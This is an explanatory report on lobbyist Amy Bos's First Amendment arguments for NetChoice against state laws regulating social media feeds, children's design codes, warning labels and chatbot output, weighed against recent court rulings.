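# Amy Bos's First Amendment arguments against regulating AI and online content

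## Amy Bos, NetChoice and the free-speech rules they invoke

Amy Bos is a lobbyist for NetChoice, a trade association in Washington, DC, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. In testimony, letters to lawmakers, veto requests and press statements, she argues that many state and federal bills on social media and artificial intelligence violate the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Most of her case depends on the premise that recommendation algorithms, content moderation and chatbot output are speech. If she is right, a state needs a strong justification to regulate them; otherwise, it can treat them much as it treats other products.

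According to *Amy Bos*, her official NetChoice biography, Bos spent 16 years on Capitol Hill, much of that time as legislative director and judiciary adviser to Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, and then worked for the Internet Association, another trade group. She joined NetChoice in January 2022. As its Director of State and Federal Affairs, she signed *Minnesota HB 2257 Opposition Testimony* (2024), which lists a First Amendment violation among four objections to the bill. She held the same title when she wrote *Testimony in Opposition Unless Amended* (2025), on a Kansas bill to keep the Chinese AI application DeepSeek off state devices. In that testimony she objected that loose wording could cover American products, but made no free-speech argument. By January 2026 she was Vice President of Government Affairs.

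NetChoice represents the businesses that these bills would regulate, and it describes its mission as making the internet safe for free enterprise and free expression. According to a footnote in the Kansas testimony, NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members.

The association also sues, and its website lists cases against officials in at least fourteen states. Its lobbyists cite the results to other legislatures. In *Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) told a Washington State Senate committee about rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and from district courts in eight states. She warned that copying the failed laws would mean "defending an unwinnable case", and said that courts consistently block such laws early and ultimately invalidate them. The record is more mixed than that, even in Florida, which is on her list. In October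 2026 a federal appeals court allowed Florida to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14 (Free Speech Center, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*, 2026). NetChoice's best-known case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, has run for five years without a final judgment.

Bos and her colleagues Patrick Hedger and Zach Lilly sign testimony and letters for NetChoice, Lilly as Director of Government Affairs. Carl Szabo, whom NetChoice has quoted as Vice President and General Counsel, comments on court rulings, and outside law firms handle much of the litigation. A lawyer before a judge must disclose controlling precedent on the other side, but a lobbyist before a committee has no such duty, so this report names the signer of each argument.

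### The order in which a court asks its questions

A court first asks whether the law regulates speech at all. A rule about which letters a newspaper prints regulates speech because it intrudes on editorial discretion, a publisher's protected choice of what to carry, leave out, rank or label. A weight limit for delivery trucks does not regulate speech, even if the trucks carry newspapers. The test also covers compelled speech, which the government forces a private party to make, such as the explanation that Florida would require platforms to send to each user whose post they remove.

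The court then asks whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. A ban on demoting posts about political candidates is content-based because it depends on what the post is about, but a ban on accounts for young children may not be. In the October 2026 ruling, the appeals court said Florida's law probably affects speech "in a content-neutral manner".

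That answer usually determines the test. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California failed that test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors. Laws that burden speech without regard to its content face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to meet because the government needs only a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Federal rules that made cable operators carry local broadcast stations survived intermediate scrutiny in 1997. The court decides whether the law stands only after choosing the test, but that choice often largely determines the outcome.

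A law can also be unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Florida's requirement that platforms moderate "in a consistent manner" or face heavy fines may be too vague.

The outcome also depends on whether the plaintiff challenges the law on its face or as applied. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid as written. In a free-speech case, the plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. NetChoice failed to show this in March 2026, when the Ninth Circuit found the record insufficient to support a facial challenge to a California age-estimation rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). An as-applied challenge is a narrower claim that the law is invalid as used against a particular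 party or activity. For example, Facebook could challenge a law's application to its own News Feed.

The plaintiff in either kind of suit can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the case continues. The court's decision rests on whether the plaintiff is likely to win, and it is not a final ruling. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) describes an injunction that NetChoice won in February 2026 against daily time limits on minors' social media use.

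Three statutes come up repeatedly in these disputes. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 (CAADCA) is a design code, a law that sets duties for how companies build online services that children are likely to use and how they handle data. California's SB 976 (2024) restricts personalized feeds for minors. Section 230 is a federal statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. NetChoice pleads it alongside the First Amendment, though the two are separate protections.

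### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing posts, because lawmakers believed the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Texas law, HB 20, covers social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly active users. It forbids them to "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint, and defines censoring to include blocking, removing, demonetizing and "de-boosting". A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and must address any appeal within 14 days.

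Florida's SB 7072 applies to companies with over $100 million in annual revenue or over 100 million monthly users, and its definition of a social media platform includes search engines. The law bars platforms from banning political candidates or demoting posts by or about them, and from acting against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. A platform that removes or alters a post must send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days.

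NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, brought facial challenges to both laws and won preliminary injunctions. The appeals courts split. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that content moderation is editorial discretion and kept most of the state's law blocked. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, called the same activity "not speech" and added that, even if it were, the state could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. They also disagreed about whether the mandatory explanations were unduly burdensome, which is the test for disclosure duties. The Eleventh Circuit thought they were, because platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day, while the Fifth thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had.

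On July 1, 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously vacated both decisions, including the one NetChoice had won. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained why the Fifth Circuit had misread the First Amendment, and Bos and her colleagues rely on that explanation.

Kagan based the explanation on older cases about newspapers, cable systems and parades. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that criticized them, because editors have the right to choose what their paper prints. In *Hurley* (1995) it held that Massachusetts could not make the organizers of a Boston parade admit a gay and lesbian group whose message they did not want to convey. The organizers had let in nearly everyone else, but the Court held that they still had the right to refuse some groups.

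Kagan concluded from these cases that an order to carry someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem if, and only if, it would alter the recipient's own expression. On the record before the Court, Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage met that condition. Both companies publish standards on what they disfavor, such as hate speech or certain kinds of misinformation, and write algorithms to apply them. Users then see a compilation that reflects those choices. As in the parade case, letting most material through does not change this.

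Texas wanted to correct the balance of viewpoints on the platforms, but Kagan wrote that a government may not restrict private speech to rebalance the speech market. Because Texas's interest failed even intermediate scrutiny, the Court never decided whether strict scrutiny applied. *Moody* is therefore not authority for Bos's statement, in testimony in Washington State, that courts "have consistently held" restrictions on curation to be subject to strict scrutiny.

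So why did NetChoice not simply win? It had attacked the laws on their face, which, Kagan wrote, "comes at a cost". A facial challenge takes two steps:

1. The court works out everything the law covers: which activities, by which companies.
2. It decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest.

Nobody had done this, and both sides had argued as if the laws governed only the main feeds of the largest platforms. But the laws might also cover direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. A company that merely transmits a private message may not be expressing anything. The Court reviews lower courts' findings rather than making the first ones itself, so it sent both cases back.

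NetChoice had an obvious reason to take the risk. A successful facial challenge strikes down the whole law for every member at once, and it gives a lobbyist a much stronger argument to use in the next statehouse than a ruling about one company's feed.

The legal weight of the free-speech discussion is disputed. Hudson (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, notes that Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, called most of it "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that the decision did not require. Masnick and Barthold's *Moody v. NetChoice* quotes Kagan's own caveat: "Nothing said here addresses any of the laws' other applications". Six justices joined the survey of precedents, but only five joined its application to Facebook and YouTube. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from a privacy group that had urged a narrow ruling, treats either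 Justice Amy Coney Barrett or Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson as the possible swing vote. Jackson did not join the application to Facebook and YouTube, so only Barrett could have been the swing vote on that part.

### Algorithms that follow the user, and AI

Barrett also wrote separately about how far the reasoning extends. In its fifth footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and disregard independent content standards. It left open whether such feeds are protected. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that lower-court judges have cited the footnote in the District of Columbia's suit against Meta and New York's suit against TikTok.

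In her concurrence, which The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, quotes at length, Barrett wrote that if people at a company decide to exclude certain content and write an algorithm to find and delete it, the First Amendment protects that. The protection applies even if no person reviews the individual deletions, because the algorithm carries out a human choice. An algorithm that only shows each user more of what that user already liked might be different. Barrett left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude anything when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to work out what that means.

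A post on the same blog, *Making Sense of Justice Barrett's NetChoice Concurrence*, calls Barrett's questions "random". No other justice joined the concurrence, and it binds no court. But she cast the fifth vote, and her test of whether a human made the expressive choice complicates any attempt to extend *Moody* from feeds to the output of a language model.

### Back in the lower courts

The Texas case has moved slowly. In August 2025 the two associations filed *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which also challenges part of a newer Texas law, HB 3133. They filed it with *Plaintiffs' Brief Regarding Texas House Bill 20* (2025), which addresses the scope of the 2021 law, the first of the two steps, a year after the Supreme Court called for it.

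Florida's case has gone further. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in November 2024 to add what they labeled an as-applied claim. In 2026, both sides asked Judge Robert Hinkle for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no important fact is in dispute. He denied both requests on June 18 in the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026).

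Florida lost because it relied entirely on the theory that the First Amendment does not apply. The state argued that algorithms choose posts to keep users engaged, with no human involved. But Hinkle found, based on evidence about six platforms, that people write the standards, build algorithms around them and keep a great deal of content off the sites. He held that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", where human judgment drives some of the selection and algorithms or AI drive the rest.

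Hinkle's answer to Barrett is the most interesting part of the order for Bos's purposes. He agreed that the technology matters, but he considered it later in the analysis, when judging whether the state's justification is good enough rather than whether a compilation is speech. A platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would fail elsewhere. On this view, a company can establish that its feed is speech and still lose the case. This is one trial judge's reading, and higher courts may not share it.

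NetChoice and CCIA did not get the ruling they sought either. On the facial claim, factual disputes about the law's full reach remained. The as-applied claim sought relief for all of the associations' members whenever they curate user posts. Hinkle called that "quasi-facial" and applied the facial standard to relief for anyone beyond a particular plaintiff. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that a party seeking relief beyond its own circumstances must meet the facial test to that extent. This is an obstacle for trade associations, which sue to win relief for many companies at once.

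The plaintiffs came closest to winning on vagueness. Florida forbids platforms to place candidates' posts either above or below other posts, and Hinkle observed that compliance is "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down. He also doubted that anyone could apply the consistency rule fairly, and noted that it fits badly with Florida's main theory because a decision made entirely by a preprogrammed algorithm is hard to call inconsistent. He thought both provisions were likely vague as applied to at least some platforms, but he left the issue for trial because the same witnesses would testify anyway.

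In NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072*, Paul Taske said that Florida's central argument "did not survive today". He was right, but five years of litigation had still not produced a final ruling for his side. The platforms have had much of what they wanted in the meantime, because the parties still comply with the 2021 injunction as narrowed by the Eleventh Circuit.

*Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a bench (non-jury) trial would follow in September. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* had given September 8 as the start date. NetChoice's page about the case lists the suit as in progress, with the June order as the last entry in the timeline, and no later ruling has been found.

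## Whether feeds and product design are protected speech

Two months after *Moody*, Bos (2024), in *Request for Veto*, asked Governor Gavin Newsom of California to reject SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Her argument about feeds has four steps:

1. An addictive feed is content that a platform has "selected" and "prioritized" for its users.
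2. Selecting and prioritizing content is editorial discretion.
3. The First Amendment protects editorial discretion, whether a newspaper, a parade organizer or a website exercises it. She cites *Tornillo*, *Hurley* and *Moody*.
4. SB 976 therefore violates the First Amendment.

The first step takes two words from a longer definition. Under SB 976, a feed is addictive only if the platform picks or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer, such as what that person watched before. Exceptions include posts from creators the user has asked to see. A platform may still show a 14-year-old whatever its staff think best, as long as it doesn't use information about that user to choose the posts. *Moody*, Bos's best authority, left open whether a feed that responds solely to behavior is speech, and those are the feeds the bill most clearly targets. The case helps her more with a feed like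 Facebook's, which combines user data with the company's own standards.

The fourth step is also hasty, because Bos does not address in this part of the letter which level of scrutiny applies or whether the state could meet it. She raises strict scrutiny only in a separate argument about age checks. She writes that a platform would have to make everyone hand over sensitive documents to identify minors, which would deter both adults and minors from lawful speech. She argues that such a law must pass strict scrutiny and that SB 976 "will surely fail".

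For this she relies on *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, and on *Brown*, the video-game case. She cites *Brown* for the rule that a state must identify an "actual problem" and cannot rely on predictions of harm without direct proof of a causal link. But her description of the two cases as striking down age-verification and parental-consent requirements is imprecise. The *Reno* statute offered age checks only as a defense to prosecution, and the *Brown* statute banned sales to minors rather than requiring parental consent.

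### What happened to SB 976

Newsom signed the bill, and NetChoice sued. Judge Edward Davila blocked two parts of it, a limit on notifications to minors and a requirement to report how many minors use a service. California did not appeal those parts of the ruling, but NetChoice appealed to get more of the act blocked. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), decided in September, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed rules, without deciding whether the feeds are speech.

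The court first objected to NetChoice suing on its members' behalf. An association can do so only if the claim does not depend on proof from each member, and this one did, because algorithms differ. Judge Ryan Nelson described a spectrum on which an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. One that promotes the platform's own message is likely protected speech, but one that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". NetChoice had named six platforms it thought the act covered but had explained how only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram worked.

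The facial challenge failed for lack of a record. SB 976 covers any site where personalized feeds are a significant part of the service, and Nelson wondered whether that included ESPN.com, chess.com and Airbnb. He conceded that current doctrine may make the showing he wanted "unrealistic".

NetChoice did win its challenge to the SB 976 rule that, by default, hides from minors the number of likes and shares a post has received. The court held that the rule is content-based because a platform may show a minor the post, and may presumably mention that other people reacted to it, but may not say how many did. The rule failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The count therefore gets more protection than the personalized ranking that selected the post, which is slightly odd, though a count plainly communicates something and a ranking may not.

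Bos's broader prediction was less accurate. NetChoice argued that the act as a whole is content-based because it focuses on social media and exempts sites limited to shopping and product reviews. The court disagreed. It applied only intermediate scrutiny to the rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, and the rule survived.

The court declined to rule on age checks because platforms do not have to perform them until January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general had not yet written the regulations. Davila had found that companies could estimate ages in the background without asking users for anything. If the final regulations allow that, Bos's premise that everyone must hand over documents would be false.

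Meta, Google and TikTok then sued in their own names and also lost, at least at the preliminary stage. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge told them predictive algorithms that show "interesting" content are not protected speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reported on August 7 that the judge had called minors' personalized feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests. The judge went further than the Ninth Circuit's "probably" and, for these feeds, rejected the second step of Bos's argument outright.

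It is also in tension with Judge Hinkle's June order in the Florida case, which treated feeds that mix human and automated choices as speech. But both judges could be right, because the laws differ. Florida's law restricts what platforms remove and demote, which depends heavily on company standards, while California's restricts only personalization.

### The design code, 2022 to 2026

The CAADCA case has a more complicated history, which the Ninth Circuit recounts in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The California legislature passed the act unanimously in 2022. In September 2023, before it took effect, Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it, finding that NetChoice was likely to win on at least one of its First Amendment theories.

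In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on a central requirement of the act, that businesses write a Data Protection Impact Assessment. This is a report on the risks their data practices pose to children and how to reduce them. The report had to cover harmful content, so a company would have had to give an opinion about the speech on its own service. The court held that this requirement likely violates the First Amendment in every application. But it threw out most of the rest of the injunction, because Freeman had not worked through the facial-challenge test that *Moody* had just clarified. Bos's SB 976 letter, written the next month, presents the ruling as a NetChoice victory and mentions only the part about the reports.

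NetChoice returned to Freeman with a broader argument. The act applies to services "likely to be accessed by children", and NetChoice argued that this definition depends on content, which would subject every duty in the act to strict scrutiny. Freeman agreed in March 2025 and blocked the whole act again. As a fallback, she also blocked seven provisions individually.

On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit undid most of that. The act lists six indicators that children are likely to use a service, and the court read any one of them as sufficient. Some concern content, such as cartoons or celebrities who appeal to children. Two concern only the audience, and a company can check those against its user data without reviewing what it publishes.

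That reading let California point to businesses that publish little or nothing. Children can use Lyft or Waymo to get a ride, StubHub or Ticketmaster to buy concert tickets, and Venmo to pay a friend. If enough children use a service, the act applies to it, and a rule about how Lyft stores a teenager's location has no obvious connection with speech. NetChoice had to account for applications of the act like these because it brought a facial challenge. It did not squarely address the examples, although Lyft, Waymo, StubHub and PayPal all appear on a list of its members that the Sixth Circuit reproduced in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). The Ninth Circuit allowed that few children might use such services, but nothing in the record settled the question, and NetChoice bore the burden.

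The challenge to age estimation failed in a similar way. A covered business must either estimate its users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. The court saw no reason this would necessarily keep anyone from any content. NetChoice cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify age but acknowledged that verification burdens adults' speech. The Ninth Circuit replied that the Texas law, unlike California's, made people prove their age before they could see the material. It also quoted the Supreme Court's remark that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". That remark comes from a case about material that is obscene for minors, so it does not settle whether age checks on ordinary social media are constitutional, but it does make *Reno* weaker support for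 Bos's argument than it was in 2024.

Four data-use rules stayed blocked, as did a ban on certain "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that substantially impair a user's ability to choose. Some of these rules forbid conduct that is "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and the court asked whether that includes sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. One child's reaction could make a company liable. Other rules make exceptions for the "best interests of children", a phrase California borrowed from family law. In family law, a judge applies it to one child on a full record, which a company designing for millions of children cannot do.

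These rulings concern vagueness. Freeman had found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its free-speech challenge to the same five rules, so a legislature could probably fix the problem by writing clearer definitions. The act's 90-day period for fixing violations was blocked along with the report requirement, and the Ninth Circuit sent the remaining questions back to Freeman, including whether the rest of the act can stand without that period. No ruling from her on those questions could be found as of early December 2026.

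### Bos's account to Rhode Island

Four weeks after the March ruling, Bos opposed a Rhode Island bill modeled on the California act. In *Rhode Island H 7632, Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Bos (2026) told a House committee that a federal court had enjoined the California law on First Amendment grounds, citing the September 2023 order. She did not mention that the Ninth Circuit had thrown out most of that order in 2024 and most of its replacement the month before she testified. She wrote in a heading that the bill "Is Already Losing in Court", but the parts of the California law still blocked were mainly the risk report and five rules that the court found too vague.

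By omitting the March ruling, Bos also left out support for her other argument. H 7632 would require "reasonable care" to avoid a heightened risk of harm to children, including "reputational injury" and unfair treatment, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for each intentional violation. Bos argued that companies could not tell what this covers and would protect themselves by removing lawful posts about mental health, politics or religion. The Ninth Circuit had just raised much the same concern about whether companies could tell what California's rules required. Rhode Island's wording is somewhat more definite than California's, since its description of an intrusion as "highly offensive to a reasonable person" is familiar from privacy law. But California's rules failed even though they borrowed wording from family law.

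Her age-check argument is weaker here. The bill's duties apply to "known children", and Bos conceded that it does not explicitly mandate age verification. She argued that companies could comply only by building the kind of identification system that the Supreme Court "has repeatedly struck down". She did not mention *Free Speech Coalition*, in which the Court had upheld one ten months earlier. SB 976 has a similar limit, since until 2027 it covers only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. The Ninth Circuit had read that limit as requiring no age checks.

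She made a stronger argument the same day against H 7953, which would bar minors from holding social media accounts and require government identification. In *Rhode Island HB 7953, the Rhode Island Social Media Regulation Act*, Bos (2026) called this a prohibition of speech rather than a regulation of it. A ban on accounts affects whatever a minor might post or read through one, and an ID rule takes away adults' anonymity as well. She also objected that the bill overrides parents who would allow an account. That objection doesn't apply to SB 976, which lets parents decide. A court might still disagree with her about H 7953, as the October ruling on Florida's ban for children under 14 suggests.

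### Speech or conduct

States and their allies answer NetChoice by distinguishing what a company says from how its product works. EPIC's *Amicus Brief NetChoice v Bonta SB 976* (2025), filed in the Ninth Circuit, argues that the Supreme Court in *Moody* signaled protection only for content-moderation decisions, and that using surveillance data to generate a feed is not expressive. Judge Davila repeatedly cited the brief EPIC filed in his court, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*.

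Suppose a feed detects that a teenager lingers on diet videos and supplies more of them. Nobody at the company decided that this teenager should see them, and the company may have no view about diets. If the state bars the company from making that inference, every video is still available to anyone who searches for it or follows its creator. On this account, SB 976 limits the use of personal data. The harm also need not depend on any message, since a child who scrolls until 3 a.m. loses the same sleep whether the videos are about diets or football. The U.S. Surgeon General's advisory on social media, which Ohio submitted as evidence in its own case, points to time spent and lost sleep as well as to content.

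NetChoice replies that its members speak to minors through personalized recommendations, so a rule about the data also controls what minors see. Bos called H 7632 "a speech regulation masquerading as a data privacy law". NetChoice adds that users have rights too, and that private accounts limit whom a minor can address and age checks deter adults. The reply works well against a duty like California's risk report, which made companies judge content, but less well against a rule that removes one input to recommendations and leaves every post available.

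Ohio offered another version of the conduct argument when it defended a 2023 state law as a regulation of contracts. The law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can agree to a social media platform's terms. On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for the state, but Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion rejected that defense. He wrote that choosing content for a feed is protected editorial activity and that the consent rule would shrink its audience. He also found the law content-based, partly because it exempts sites where users only comment on stories from established news outlets. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. Clay agreed with NetChoice on every step of the argument that Bos makes to legislatures, but he held that the law satisfies strict scrutiny.

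Clay distinguished Ohio's law from the California law in *Brown*, which singled out violent games, because Ohio does not choose which ideas to keep from children. He also considered Ohio's evidence stronger and thought that a parent's involvement would itself reduce the harm. The evidence is the weak point in his reasoning, since Bos reads *Brown* as requiring direct proof. Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence shows only correlation, though some experiments suggest that social media causes psychological harm. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice.

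No other judge joined Clay's strict scrutiny analysis. Judge Batchelder agreed that the facial challenge failed, but according to Clay, she would not have reached the merits because NetChoice had not first established the law's full scope. Judge Ritz dissented. The ruling lets Ohio enforce its law, but Clay's reasoning does not bind later cases.

Clay would also have stopped NetChoice from asserting children's rights, since its members profit from the attention that Ohio wants to limit. Even if the broadest reading of the First Amendment harmed minors, he wrote, NetChoice "would presumably still support it". Bos often relies on minors' rights alongside the platforms', so this objection would apply to much of her testimony if other judges adopted it.

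Reason's *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media* (2026) objects that Clay ignored adults, whose ages a site must also check before it can apply special rules to minors. NetChoice had made the same point in court, and *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* (So, 2026) reported that the group planned to appeal. The Supreme Court may not be receptive. It has let Texas enforce a law that makes app stores block minors' downloads without parental consent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*, although such an order does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

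### Warning labels

NetChoice has done better against laws that dictate or forbid a particular statement, such as California's rules on risk reports and like counts. Its newest suit, filed against New York on November 13, 2026, challenges another law of this type, S4505. According to Foster (2026) in *NetChoice Sues New York*, the law makes websites post "state-scripted" warnings.

According to Pauze (2026), in *New York Wants To Force Social Media Apps To Display Mental Health*, the law covers platforms with an addictive feed, autoplay or infinite scroll. From January 1, 2027, they must show an unskippable 10-second warning when a user first opens the app each day, and a 30-second warning after three hours of use. The warning text cites the Surgeon General and says that excessive use "may be associated with significant mental health harms". Everyone sees it unless the platform has reasonably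 determined that the user is over 17.

New York can compare its required warning to the label on a cigarette packet. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a sale. NetChoice answers that the harms are disputed, that the text misstates what the Surgeon General found, and that the warning, unlike a packet label, repeatedly blocks access to other people's speech. This argument does not depend on the algorithm being expressive, because users' posts are speech however a platform ranks them, and the company still has to display the state's words.

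A federal judge in Colorado recently accepted a similar argument and blocked that state's warning-label law. The judge held that *Zauderer* did not apply because social media content is noncommercial speech, and that the state's "laudable goal" did not justify the mandate. NetChoice is also challenging warning-label laws in Minnesota and California. In the California case, it argues that the state may not force services to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

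## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

In April 2026 a Minnesota Senate committee considered SF 4997, a bill to stop chatbots from giving "substantive" information or advice that a human would need a professional license to give. Users could sue for damages and attorney's fees, and a disclaimer would not protect the company. Bos signed the testimony that NetChoice (2026) submitted against the bill on April 24.

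Suppose a tenant gets an eviction notice and asks a chatbot how to answer it. The chatbot explains how the hearing works, picks a defense based on what the tenant has said about a broken furnace, and drafts a reply to the court. A neighbor who did the last two things without a law license would risk a charge of unauthorized practice, so the bill probably forbids the chatbot to do them. Bos's argument, applied to this case, goes as follows:

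1. The First Amendment protects information that reaches people through "technological intermediaries" as well as from human speakers.
2. The chatbot's reply to the tenant is information of this kind.
3. The bill bans the reply because of its content. The same chatbot may help the tenant plan the move.
4. Minnesota could protect the tenant by a narrower means, a disclaimer, but the bill rejects disclaimers.
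5. The bill therefore probably violates the First Amendment.

Bos says courts "have consistently held" the first premise, though she cites no case. The premise is generally sound, since booksellers, cable operators and websites all have some protection when they carry other people's words. But an intermediary carries one person's words to another, and nobody had written the answer to the tenant's question before the tenant asked it. The second premise is therefore the disputed one, and Bos does not argue for it.

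She leaves the same gap in her statement on the CHATBOT Act, a U.S. Senate bill that she says would require ID checks and proof that an adult is the child's parent. In NetChoice's *CHATBOTS Shouldn’t Be Legislative Vehicles for Government Censorship*, she said the Supreme Court has been clear that "new technology does not create a First Amendment exception". The Court said in *Brown*, the video-game case, that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium of communication appears. But people had written the dialogue in those games, so *Brown* does not settle whether a chatbot is a medium in the same sense.

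### The developer's choices and the user's right to receive information

NetChoice gives two reasons for protecting chatbot output, often without separating them. One is the developer's editorial discretion over its model. The other is the user's right to receive information, which does not depend on whether the developer has expressed anything.

In testimony published by NetChoice (2026), Bos relied on users' right to receive information to oppose Michigan's SB 760. The bill covers "companion" chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. Bos likened a chatbot to a book, a film or a newspaper as a medium for ideas, and said the Supreme Court had made clear that people have a right to information generated by AI. The Court has often recognized a right to receive information, but it has never applied that right to machine-generated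 text.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), from the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, makes the fullest case for both grounds and treats them separately. To support the user's right, Barthold relies partly on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it, because the law limited the addressee's First Amendment rights. This is a good precedent for Bos because the decision did not depend on whether the foreign publisher had any First Amendment rights.

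Barthold also uses *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court held that a city could not make a bookseller strictly liable for an obscene book in his shop. A bookseller who faced that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would have less to read. Similarly, a company that might be sued over its chatbot's legal answers may block all of them, including plain explanations of how an eviction hearing works. Bos makes the same prediction about SF 4997, saying companies would "over-censor outputs or withdraw services entirely".

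Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to receive information as completing a speaker's right to provide it, but he answers that other decisions value information for its own sake. That is a fair reading, but people wrote both the propaganda in *Lamont* and the book in *Smith*, so a judge could distinguish those cases.

On editorial discretion, Barthold points out that developers choose the training data and objectives and decide what a model will refuse to do. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google, which then changed the system. Barthold takes this as evidence that the public sees a model's output as the developer's expression.

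The example shows that a developer controls a model's general tendencies, but nobody at the company decided that this tenant should raise the broken furnace. Barthold thinks this doesn't matter as long as a human made some choice along the way and the result is expressive. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and the parade organizers in *Hurley* let in nearly everyone. The argument works best for a developer's policies. Letting a model answer legal questions is a little like running a legal advice column, and a state that forbids it overrides a choice people made.

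Bos weakened this argument herself a month after the Minnesota testimony. She testified against Illinois's SB 316, which would leave companies open to product liability suits over AI companions. She objected that AI systems have "emergent properties" that their creators "did not specifically program", and that no company can foresee every output (NetChoice, 2026). A developer can make editorial choices about a model and still not program or foresee everything it produces. But Justice Barrett asked in *Moody* whether a human being had made the expressive choice, and a company that says it could not foresee an answer will find it harder to claim that answer as its own expression.

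The user's right to receive information does not have this problem. Barthold says that AI agents might one day operate so far from human direction that nobody's editorial rights would apply, and that he would then fall back on the user's right. That right is also the better basis for Bos's argument, at least where a law bans answers that users want.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

One federal judge has considered both grounds. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that listeners have a right to receive speech whatever its source.

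Garcia replied that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intent to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center, she cited an older case in which a court joked about the free-speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. The company called that precedent "misplaced" when applied to chatbots.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage, and said the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Conway relied on Barrett's question about human choice and thought the chatbot's output looked more like the result of decisions left to an AI.

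Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* overstates Conway's decision by reporting it as a ruling that AI output is not protected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls it a "punt". Conway also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. In the Ohio case, by contrast, Judge Clay would not have let NetChoice assert minors' rights.

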